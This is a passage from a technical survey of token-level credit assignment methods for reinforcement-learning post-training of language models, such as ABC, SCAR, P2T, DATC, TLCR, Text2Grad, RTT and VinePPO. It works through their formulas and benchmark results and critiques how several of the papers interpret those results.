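Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected total any policy could achieve from prefix $s$, counting both the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If all the reward comes at the end, $r(s_t, y_t)$ is zero for every token before the last, and the score of each of those tokens is the change in $V^*$. The scores again add up to the final reward minus a quantity that depends only on the prompt.

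This is RED's subtraction with $V^*$ in place of the reward model's score for unfinished text. $V^*$ depends on where a prefix can lead, so it doesn't penalise a sentence for being unfinished. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the probability of "state" after "It lies in the" from 1/6 to 1/60, "state" scores $0.1 \times \ln(1/10) = -0.23$. If the probabilities of "of" and "Victoria" haven't changed, both score zero.

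The scores take little compute, since they need only the token probabilities from the trained model and the starting model. They are exact only for a policy that has fully optimised its reward, which a real DPO model only approximates. They also can't be used to identify which word the annotators disliked, because the data would be the same whether an annotator objected to "Victoria" or to "state". For any function $\Phi$ of the prefix, adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward leaves the preferences and the best policy unchanged, because the additions cancel over the response, apart from terms that both responses in a pair share.

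*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* cites the derivation as showing that DPO can assign credit to tokens. Rafailov and colleagues are more careful in their abstract, where they mention "some type of credit assignment".

### Attention weights

The problem of unfinished text disappears if the reward model only ever sees the finished response. Attention Based Credit, or ABC, does this by reading off how strongly the reward model attends to each token when it computes the final score. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take these weights from the last layer, average them over its parallel attention units, and scale them to add up to 1 over the response. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$, its credit is

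$$c_t = \alpha_t\, r(x, y)$$

The reward model already computes these weights, so the method adds almost no computation. However, it requires the policy and the reward model to split text into the same tokens.

Chan and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO and with an even split that gives every token the same share. The figures are average rewards during training, with the policy model in brackets:

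| Task | Ordinary PPO | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the even split achieves most of the gain even though it contains no information about which tokens matter. When the researchers forced GPT-2 to write longer reviews, ordinary PPO became unstable and some runs failed, while the even split and ABC remained stable. Much of the benefit, at least for long responses, may come from giving the reward in small amounts rather than from rewarding the right tokens.

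All of ABC's credits for a response have the same sign as the response's score. The Canberra response scores 0.2, so "Victoria" gets positive credit, and that credit grows as the reward model attends more to the error. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The sign is also arbitrary, because a reward model has no natural zero. Subtracting 1 from every score would make all the credits in this response negative but would not change RED's differences.

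They also argue that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged. Their proof assumes that the credit assigned so far depends only on the prefix, as it does in RED. But in ABC, both the attention weights and the final score depend on how the response ends. Suppose one sentence is left to write. Ending A would give the response a score of 1.0, with 90% of the attention on the earlier text. Ending B would give it a score of 0.5, with 10% of the attention on the earlier text. The tokens of ending A then receive 0.1 in total, and those of ending B receive 0.45. The rest of A's reward goes to text the policy has already written, and the usual algorithm doesn't count that reward when updating the ending. Training therefore favours B, even though it produces the worse response.

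The total reward over the response is still correct, so the objective is formally unchanged, but the update no longer follows it. Learned sentence weights carry the same risk, since they also depend on the whole response. Giving part of the original score at the end of the response reduces this risk. If half the reward is divided according to attention and half is given at the end, A receives 0.55 and B receives 0.475, which restores the correct order.

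In the RED experiments, ABC did worse than ordinary PPO on Nectar, with an average reward of −0.43 against 1.46 for LLaMA-7B.

### Shapley values

Shapley values can be negative, so they can assign negative credit. In SCAR, Cao and colleagues treat the tokens, phrases or sentences of a response as players and use the reward model to score versions of the response with some of them blanked out. In one film review, the phrase "disturbing to sit through" gets negative credit, while "powerful" gets +2.2 and "moving" gets +4.0. For the same sentence, ABC puts much of the credit on the final full stop.

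An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of players, or about a million scores for 20 players. SCAR uses an approximation called the Owen value, which arranges the players in nested groups, such as words within phrases. It tries combinations of players within one group while keeping every other group either fully present or fully blank. The number of scores needed then grows with the square of the number of players.

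Even so, the compute required depends mostly on the size of the unit. For a summarization model with 1 billion parameters, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as players and 7 with phrases. The two methods reached similar rewards, but each was run only once.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries (Pythia, 1 billion parameters) | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
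| Helpful dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These are average rewards on test prompts. AI judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those of ordinary PPO 61.2% of the time and its dialogue responses 56.3% of the time. The even split helped on film reviews and hurt in dialogue. Chan and colleagues found the opposite, which may be partly because they measured reward during training rather than after it. Still, the benefit of merely spreading a reward seems to depend on details of the set-up.

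Shapley shares add up to the response's score, and Cao and colleagues conclude from this that using them doesn't change the best policy. However, like attention weights, the shares depend on text written later. Suppose the earlier text scores 0 by itself. An ending that scores 0 alone but brings the full response to 1.0 gets a share of 0.5, the average of the 1 it adds when it comes second and the 0 it adds when it comes first. An ending that scores 0.8 with or without the earlier text gets 0.8. The second ending gives a worse response but gets a larger share, so training may favor sentences that stand on their own over sentences that build on what came before.

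Like unfinished text, text full of gaps may get unreliable scores, because the reward model was rarely trained on it. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward model can score such text, and note that this rules out rewards that only check a final answer.

### Estimates from the reward model's gradient

Blanking one token at a time is simpler than computing Shapley values, but it still takes one run of the reward model per token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate all the effects at once. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $e_\varnothing$ that of a padding token, the estimated effect of replacing one with the other is

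$$I_t \approx \nabla_{e_t} R \cdot (e_t - e_\varnothing)$$

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient $\nabla_{e_t} R$ for every token. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two embeddings. It can therefore miss effects that depend on changing several tokens together, as gradient salience did when both "state of" and "Victoria" had to change.

Their method, P2T, works with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Every token first receives its step's score, $R_s$, and then a bonus in proportion to the size of its estimated effect:

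$$R_t = R_s + \eta\, \frac{|I_t|}{\sum_{j} |I_j|}\, R_s$$

The sum is over the tokens in the step, and $\eta$ is normally 0.5. Training adds this reward to the usual GRPO advantage, so P2T supplements the final reward instead of dividing it.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with GRPO, 50.6% with step scores added, and 53.8% with P2T. Wu and colleagues attribute the last 3.2 points to crediting tokens. That is a large gain for such a small change, since in a step of 50 tokens the bonus averages 1% of the step's score, although a few tokens may receive most of it. They did not run a control with the bonuses shuffled among the tokens.

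P2T also ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score, so a token that strongly lowered the score of a correct step gets a large bonus. A version that used the signs did worse, at 52.6%. The size of $I_t$ is better understood as a guess at which tokens matter than as credit.

The choice of blank mattered as much as the method. Results fell to 52.5% with the average embedding of the vocabulary, 51.4% with an all-zero embedding, and 50.3% with the token that marks the end of a response, which is slightly worse than not dividing the score. The average and all-zero embeddings are artificial inputs that did not appear in the model's training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end-of-response token interferes because it is closely tied to the completeness of a response, which the reward model scores.

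*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment*, or DATC, uses the same gradient but compares each token with what the policy might have written instead of with a blank. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, compute it in three steps:

1. For every possible token $b$ at position $t$, the gradient gives an estimated score. Subtracting the policy's average over all tokens gives $C_t(b)$, an estimate of how much better $b$ is than the policy's usual choice.
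2. The credit of the token actually written, $a$, measures how well a push on its probability agrees with the direction that raises the reward. If $p(b)$ is the policy's probability for $b$ and $\sigma$ the scale by which GRPO divides its scores, then
$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p(a)\, C_t(a) - \sum_b p(b)^2\, C_t(b)\Big]$$
3. The response's advantage $A$ is multiplied by a weight for each token, $w_t = T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A d/\tau)$. The weights average 1, and the temperature $\tau$ keeps them between ¼ and 4.

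In the earlier example, "It lies in the" is followed by "Australian" with probability 5/6 and "state" with probability 1/6. Their estimated scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and $\sigma = 1$. The average score is 0.7, so $C$ is +0.1 for "Australian" and −0.5 for "state". The credit $d_t$ is then +0.03 for "Australian" and −0.14 for "state". A token that the policy was certain to write would get zero credit, as it would with a true advantage. In a response with a negative advantage, "state" therefore receives more of the penalty than such a token. But the gradient comes from the finished response, so it estimates the effect of writing "Australian" and keeping "of Victoria" after it.

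The weights are always positive, so DATC never reverses the direction in which GRPO pushes a token. But it changes the average update, because a token's weight depends on which token the policy chose. Hu and colleagues prove that the reweighting raises the predicted reward, but only for a simplified model in which the score changes linearly and each position can change independently.

They tested several methods on Qwen3-14B-Base with the same starting model and training settings. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, report win rates against reference responses:

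| Method | Average reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.75 | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each response | 10.73 | 32.6% | 27.0% |

RED did much worse than GRPO, even on the reward model's own score. GRPO also has no value function, so this is a third case in which prefix scores did poorly without one. P2T roughly tied with GRPO, which suggests that P2T's gains in mathematics may depend on a reward model trained to judge steps.

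The shuffled weights are the control that P2T lacked. They have the same sizes as DATC's weights but are assigned to the wrong tokens, and training with them worked slightly worse than GRPO. DATC's advantage therefore comes from where it puts the weight, at least for this model. The gain was much smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, whose AlpacaEval win rate rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three runs of DATC. DATC increased total GPU time by 5.7% to 9.1%.

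## Marks and edits that show which parts are good or bad

Dividing a reward model's score among the parts of a response can't reveal an error the reward model missed. The alternative is to collect new information about those parts by having a person or a second model mark the bad stretch, rewrite it, or name the requirement it breaks.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark three types of error in answers to factual questions. Each type had its own reward model and its own unit:

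| Error | Unit that gets the reward |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence |
| Missing information | Whole response |

PPO then applied each reward at the last token of the unit of text it scored, so the Canberra response would get its factual penalty at the end of the third sentence. A small model, T5-large, did better on all three error types when trained this way than one trained on preferences. Workers took about six minutes to mark one answer, and about as long to compare four answers in pairs.

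In the paper's toxicity experiment, the sentence rewards came from a toxicity detector, not from these marks. They were differences between the detector's scores for unfinished text, as in RED. GPT-2's toxicity score was 0.081 after training with these rewards and 0.130 with a single reward.

### Highlighting and rewriting spans

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, turned marks into edits. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each. Four annotators highlighted the spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list (such as "It's too wordy"), and chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per response.

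The same Llama model, not the annotators, rewrote the responses. Its prompt contained the source document and all of one annotator's marks and reasons. It worked from left to right, fixed one disliked span per step, and wrote out the full response after each fix. This produced a chain $a^0, a^1, \dots, a^*$ from the original response to the final rewrite. An automatic check rejected chains in which a step changed several places at once. Each pair of adjacent versions became a preference pair with the later version preferred, so 277 responses gave 1,303 pairs.

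The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs and on several alternatives. Human judges compared the resulting models' answers 263 times, and a GPT-4 judge did so 2,898 times. Elo ratings summarise the results, and a higher rating means more wins.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
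| Fine-tuning on final rewrites only | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring steps, random subset | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 169-point lead of stepwise edits over ordinary rankings means winning about 73% of comparisons. Their 22-point lead over full rewrites means winning about 53% and is not statistically significant. With equal numbers of pairs, human judges rated stepwise edits slightly above full rewrites, while GPT-4 rated them slightly below. The experiment therefore supports collecting marks and revising the text, but it gives little evidence that training on one-span pairs works better than training on a single pair containing every correction.

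All the models trained on edits were first fine-tuned on the final rewrites, but the model trained on ordinary rankings was not. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap between them, because the fine-tuning alone brought no improvement.

Marking increased annotation time by only 9%, from 419 seconds per item with a ranking alone to 455 seconds with marks, probably because annotators must read two long answers carefully even to rank them. The marks also produced about ten pairs per item instead of one, but the result for the random subset suggests that the extra pairs helped little.

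A step in the chain can also make the text worse. If an annotator marked "state of" and "Victoria" separately, fixing only the first would give "It lies in the Victoria", and training would still treat this version as an improvement. Llama could edit beyond the marked words, which should prevent some of these errors. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate versions may be inconsistent. They also report that ordinary DPO could fail completely on the stepwise pairs, so they used a variant designed for similar responses.

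### Edits as token labels

An edit can also label individual tokens, since a program can compare the two versions and list what changed. Xu and colleagues had Claude-2 improve the less preferred response in each pair with as few changes as possible. They then trained a reward model that gives every token a reward $r_t$ and scores a response by the average. If the original $y$ and the edited version $y'$ both have $T$ tokens, and the unchanged tokens keep their rewards, those tokens cancel:

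$$R(y') - R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\sum_{t \in \text{edited}} r'_t - \sum_{t \in \text{edited}} r_t\Big]$$

"It lies in the state of Victoria" and "It lies in the Australian Capital Territory" both have seven words. If each word is one token, the scores for the shared words "It lies in the" cancel, and training raises the total for "Australian Capital Territory" above the total for "state of Victoria". This pair doesn't determine how to divide the penalty among the last three words, so the reward model has to learn that from other examples. When the lengths differ, the cancellation is only approximate.

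LLaMA-7B trained with these token rewards won 51.6% of comparisons against a fixed reference model. It won 51.2% when trained on the same edited data with a response-level reward, and 46.5% when trained with ordinary PPO on the original preferences (all ±1.8 points). Nearly all of the gain came from the edited data rather than the token rewards. The figure for ordinary PPO comes from the benchmark's publication, not a new run, so even that gain is somewhat uncertain.

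*TLCR* (2024) reports the opposite pattern. GPT-4 received both the preferred and the rejected response, then minimally edited the rejected one. A program then found the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected response into the edited one. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced were negative, tokens it put in were positive, and the rest were neutral.

A discriminator, here a classifier built from Llama-2-7B, learns to predict these labels from the prompt and the text up to the token. Its output $D_t$ is trained towards 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one. The reward is

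$$r_t = 2D_t - 1$$

An output of 0.9 gives a reward of +0.8, and an output of 0.05 gives −0.9. The meaning of these grades follows from the training targets. If tokens like this one are positive with probability $p_+$, neutral with $p_0$ and negative with $p_-$, the best prediction is $D_t = p_+ + p_0/2$. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

$$r_t = 2p_+ + p_0 - 1 = p_+ - p_-$$

A token's reward is the probability that the editor would have added it minus the probability that the editor would have deleted it. The reward therefore measures how predictable a correction is rather than how serious the error is. A harmless misspelling that GPT-4 always corrects would get −1, while a false claim that it corrects half the time would get −0.5.

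The model trained with graded rewards scored 5.04 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10. Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 led to a score of 4.89, and ordinary PPO to 4.68. PPO with a response-level reward trained on the edited pairs scored 4.21, so here the edited data lowered the score when used without the token labels. The two studies used different editing models, preference data and judges, and the difference in either editing models or preference data could explain the conflicting results.

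Token rewards also create an incentive to change the length of a response. *TLCR* reports that a policy trained without negative rewards wrote longer responses to collect more positive rewards, while one trained without positive rewards wrote shorter responses.

### Critiques that point to spans

People often explain in words what is wrong with a response. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts such explanations into token rewards. GPT-4o writes a critique of a response, then uses it to pick out and quote good and poor spans. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to produce both the critique and the quoted spans, and serves as the reward model. Every token in a good span gets +1, every token in a poor span gets −1, and the rest get 0. PPO uses these rewards in place of a single score.

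| Task and policy | Measure | Ordinary PPO | Marks without a critique | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | ROUGE-L (overlap with a reference) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | Average share of problems solved | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| General requests, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval win rate | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

The paper's text overstates two of the gains over PPO. It reports a gain of 6.7 points in ROUGE-L, where the table shows 2.9, and 3.6 points on the programming test HumanEval+, where the table shows 0.6.

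The middle column shows results when GPT-4o marked spans without first reasoning about the response. Training on those marks gave worse results than ordinary PPO, which uses no marks, on code and general requests. Labelling about 70% of the tokens in each summary instead of 30% also lowered ROUGE-L to 0.196, about the same as before reinforcement learning.

### Does early feedback count three times as much?

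Wang and colleagues also argue that token-level feedback is nearly three times as effective for early credit assignment. Their calculation concerns an error at token $k$ of a response with $T$ tokens. PPO's advantage estimate shrinks a later reward by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ for each token of distance, where $\gamma$ is the discount and $\lambda$ controls how far the estimate looks ahead. A penalty given at token $k$ reaches that token in full, whereas the same penalty given at the end has shrunk to $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-k}$. The ratio is

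$$(\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)} = 0.95^{-20} \approx 2.8$$

for an error 20 tokens before the end. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.99$ the ratio is 1.2, and with $\gamma\lambda = 1$ it is exactly 1. With 0.95 and an error 200 tokens before the end, it is about 28,500. The ratio thus describes how quickly a reward at the end fades under one setting. It contains nothing about whether the feedback identifies the right words.

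The derivation also holds the value function fixed. With an accurate value function and $\gamma = 1$, the two ways of distributing the same total reward give the same advantages, for the same reason that RED would then make no difference to PPO. Better evidence for the method comes from training on summaries, where it converged 22% faster than ordinary PPO.

### Linking requirements to tokens

A rubric lists requirements for a response, such as "Do not include the word 'ride'" or a medical fact that the answer has to state. Ordinary rubric training checks each requirement and combines the results into one score. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) keeps the results separate. Its method, RTT, trains a discriminator to predict how relevant each token is to a given requirement, using 62,714 examples labelled by a strong language model. A separate rule or judging model decides whether the response meets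 the requirement.

If token $t$ has relevance $p_t$, its reward is $+p_t$ when the response meets the requirement and $-p_t$ when it doesn't. RTT then subtracts the mean reward over the response and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a response of ten tokens contains one forbidden word with relevance 1, and the other tokens have relevance 0. The mean reward is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the forbidden word gets −3 and every other token gets +0.33. These values sum to zero, so they only shift credit within the response. RTT averages each token's values over all requirements, halves the result, and adds the ordinary response-level advantage.

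The table below compares RTT with training on a response-level reward, which is given only when a response meets every requirement. Each cell shows the share of prompts for which the response met every requirement, first under response-level training and then under RTT.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 83.0% → 85.2% | 33.0% → 34.7% | 74.3% → 76.8% | 47.3% → 47.5% |
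| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79.7% → 82.3% | 32.0% → 32.3% | 69.4% → 71.8% | 32.1% → 32.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 76.2% → 79.5% | 24.2% → 26.2% | 66.8% → 68.6% | 35.3% → 38.0% |

The gains are consistent but small, and the discriminator added 8.5% to the computing time. With random relevance scores, Qwen3-4B fell from 83.4% before training to 70.4% on IFEval. So where credit is assigned matters on IFEval, though on IFBench random scores did no worse than response-level training.

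Two methods from October 2026 build on the same idea. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate advantage for each requirement by comparing the response with others to the same prompt. If a response gains 0.2 on one requirement and loses 0.2 on another, the two cancel out in ordinary training and the model learns nothing, whereas CoCA can reward some tokens and penalise others. It finds the relevant tokens by putting the requirement into the prompt and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions shift. These shifts don't show whether a token helped, so CoCA uses the judge's verdict to decide between reward and penalty. With Qwen3-8B, it improved on ordinary rubric training by 4.2% on average across medical and scientific tests. Training the model to imitate its own predictions when shown the rubric lowered its average score from 55.3% to 50.4%.

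*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares assigning each requirement's advantage to all tokens with assigning it mainly to the relevant ones. Targeted assignment scored 2.4 and 3.2 points higher on IFBench after training with five to thirteen requirements per prompt, and 1.3 and 1.6 points higher on writing database queries, which used only three rewards. This is consistent with uniform credit getting worse as more requirements share the same tokens, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

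### Marks with different boundaries

Annotators rarely mark the same stretch of text. Wu and colleagues found low agreement on exact boundaries but reasonable agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so they used the sentence as the unit. Among CH-Wang's annotators, agreement on exact spans was negligible, but agreement on which response was better was moderate (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the differences in spans aren't real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault and an annotator might endorse marks that someone else made.

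The boundaries of a marked span still affect training when every token in it gets its own reward. One annotator might mark "Victoria", another "state of Victoria", and a third the whole sentence. If each marked word gets a reward of −1, the total for the same error is −1, −3 or −7. In Text2Grad's summaries, poor spans ranged from 1 to 22 tokens. Giving each sentence a single reward avoids this problem.

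A reader may also mark a word that comes after the choice that caused the error, such as "Victoria" when the policy went wrong at "state". If the mark is used as a reward and the value function is accurate, PPO still gives the negative advantage to "state". A method that uses marks directly as training weights doesn't make this correction, so penalising only "Victoria" would push the policy towards "New South Wales", which is also wrong.

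### Errors of the judging model

When a model supplies the marks, its mistakes become training signals. In Text2Grad, the trained reward model often differs from GPT-4o, whose marks it learned to copy:

| Data | Penalised tokens that GPT-4o also penalised | GPT-4o's penalised tokens that the reward model found |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 84% | 71% |
| Summaries | 58% | 43% |
| General questions | 46% | 22% |

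People who reviewed samples of the critiques and marks nevertheless judged 94% correct for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for general questions. The two results are compatible, since a reviewer can accept a reasonable mark that GPT-4o didn't make. But checking whether a mark is correct is a weak test for missed errors. Wang and colleagues argue that missing an error is less harmful than penalising good text, because a missed token gets no reward. On general questions, however, more than half of the penalties fall on tokens that GPT-4o had not penalised.

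*TLCR*'s discriminator matched 81.4% of held-out labels, but GPT-4 produced these labels too, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people. The discriminator is also given no reference text, so it can recognise a false date only from what it learned in training. It started from the same Llama-2-7B model as the policy, so the two may share factual errors.

In RTT, if the judge wrongly decides that a response breaks a requirement, the discriminator assigns the strongest penalty to exactly the words that meet that requirement.

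### Missing information

If the user also asked for Canberra's population and the response leaves it out, the response is worse, but it contains no wrong word to mark. Wu and colleagues therefore give a score to the whole response, and their annotators mark the missing information in the source passage.

When a required element is absent, RTT's training labels mark every token as irrelevant, so only the response-level advantage penalizes the omission. Dividing the discriminator's scores by the standard deviation could undo this. If the scores are all close to zero but not identical, the division enlarges their random differences to the scale of a clear violation, unless the program sets a minimum for the divisor.

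Text2Grad can penalize phrases that did not cause the problem. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but it marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor spans. Its instructions allow this, because a span can count as poor if more important content could replace it. Training then discourages these phrases but doesn't reward the missing fact.

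Edits work better than marks for omissions, because the editor can write the missing sentence. *TLCR* labels the added tokens as positive, and CH-Wang's method treats the completed response as the preferred one.

Substitution can also assign an omission to the token that ends the response. Suppose the response scores 0.8 if it includes the population and 0.4 if it doesn't, and that just before the end the policy would still add it 60% of the time. The value at that point is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. Ending the response lowers the value to 0.4, so the end token gets a credit of −0.24.

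## Predicting success from an unfinished response

Marks and edits require someone to judge each part of a response. Another method uses only the final results of many responses. It estimates the value of each prefix, which for right-or-wrong rewards is the policy's chance of succeeding from that point, and credits each unit with the change in value when it is added. *OPPO* (2026) describes this change as the ideal credit for a token.

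Suppose a solution has four sentences. The chance of success is 0.5 both before and after the first sentence. The second contains a mistake, which lowers the chance to 0.1. The third corrects the mistake and raises it to 0.6, and the fourth gives the right answer. The credits are 0, −0.4, +0.5 and +0.4. They add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5, so the policy gains nothing overall by making a mistake and then correcting it. GRPO would give all four sentences the same advantage.

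A value depends on what the policy is likely to write next, unlike a reward model's score for unfinished text. PPO estimates this value with a value function, or critic, which is usually a copy of the language model that outputs a number at each token. Training reduces the squared difference between that number and the final reward. Every prefix of a response has the same target, so in this example the target is 1 even right after the mistake. The critic can learn that the true value there is 0.1 only from other responses in which similar mistakes led to wrong answers.

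### Trading bias against noise

PPO turns the critic's predictions into advantages with a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who used it to teach simulated robots to walk. If $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, the formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

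The value after the end of the response is zero, and language-model training usually sets the discount $\gamma$ to 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just the next change in value. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and the estimate is $R - V(s_t)$. Treating each sentence as one step, the example gives:

| Sentence | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
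| First | 0 | −0.025 | +0.5 |
| Mistake | −0.4 | −0.05 | +0.5 |
| Correction | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Right answer | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the mistake gets +0.5 because this response happened to reach the correct answer. Nine times in ten the same mistake leads to a wrong answer and gets −0.5, so its average is the correct −0.4. This average is right however inaccurate the critic is, because the value serves only as a baseline. But any single response gives a very noisy estimate.

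With $\lambda = 0$ and an accurate critic, the mistake gets −0.4 every time. But if the critic wrongly predicts 0.6 after the mistake, the mistake gets +0.1 every time, and more samples don't correct the error. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias worse than noise because it can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

A reward's weight shrinks with each token of distance, so at $\lambda = 0.99$ a reward 1,000 tokens later keeps only 0.004% of its weight. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, advise against low values for language models because of the bias, and they use $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments. They also tried 0.999888, at which a reward 8,192 tokens away keeps 40% of its weight. This value gave clearly better results than $\lambda = 1$ on a set of reasoning puzzles.

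### What PPO's critic got wrong

In *VinePPO* (2025, first released in 2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues tested how accurate PPO's critic is. They sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step and used the success rate as the true value, with a standard error of at most 0.03. Their largest model was DeepSeekMath 7B, which they trained on the MATH competition problems.

The critic's average error on MATH was 0.11, and it often gave high values to hopeless prefixes and low values to promising ones. It was still well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in values across the paper's tasks. Its error grew as the solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this is because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied.

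The most important test for credit assignment was whether the critic gave the highest value to the best of five next steps sampled from the same prefix. For most of training, it did little better than chance (20%). Estimates from a few sampled continuations usually found the best step, so near-ties between the steps don't explain the critic's poor performance.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure. It compares the critic's predicted changes in value between fixed points in a response with changes estimated from continuations. The critic predicted the right direction 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one solution, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the chance of success by 0.992, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Sampling noise accounts for some disagreements, but in a separate test with a fixed policy, limiting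 the comparison to changes larger than their noise raised a standard critic's accuracy only to about 51%.

Their remedy is a critic that predicts the change in value at each token and adds up the changes, instead of predicting each value separately. In the fixed-policy test, it predicted the direction of the clearer changes correctly 53.9% of the time. Training with it raised average mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. These gains are large for such a small improvement in predicting direction, so the new critic may also help in other ways.

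### Replacing the critic with continuations

VinePPO estimates value without a critic. The policy samples nine continuations from the start of each reasoning step, and their success rate is the estimated value at that point. A step's advantage is the change in estimated value from its start to the start of the next step. All tokens in a step share this advantage, which saves computation, although *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, describes sampling of this kind as giving "token-level advantages". On MATH, a step ends at a line break or a punctuation mark outside a formula, so it can be shorter than a sentence, and the method tries to split steps longer than 100 characters. On grade-school problems, each line is a step.

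In the paper's opening example, a model has to find a ratio that makes a product of complex numbers purely imaginary. Expanding the product raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 1.0, so every token in that step gets a credit of +0.6, while tokens in the other four steps get zero.

The table shows accuracy after training on equal numbers of responses, not counting the continuations.

| Model and dataset | Before | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
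|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

On MATH, the continuations made each training step take almost five times as long for the small model and almost twice as long for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and two thirds of the time for the large one.

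Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's gain over PPO to better value estimates, which they describe as the only difference between the two methods. But the best PPO settings they found used $\lambda = 1$, so PPO weighted tokens by $R - V(s_t)$, while VinePPO used changes in value, as PPO does with $\lambda = 0$. With one continuation per step, VinePPO can only estimate a value as 0 or 1, yet the small model still reached 19.9% on MATH, compared with 18.1% with PPO. Part of the gain may therefore come from using changes in value, even when the value estimates are crude.

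### Showing the critic other attempts

Generating nine continuations per token would be too slow for long responses, so a better critic would be useful. An ordinary critic has to infer both the right answer and how the policy tends to continue. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (November 2026), Manvi, Hong and colleagues give the critic evidence about both by including other attempts at the same problem, each with its reward, in its input.

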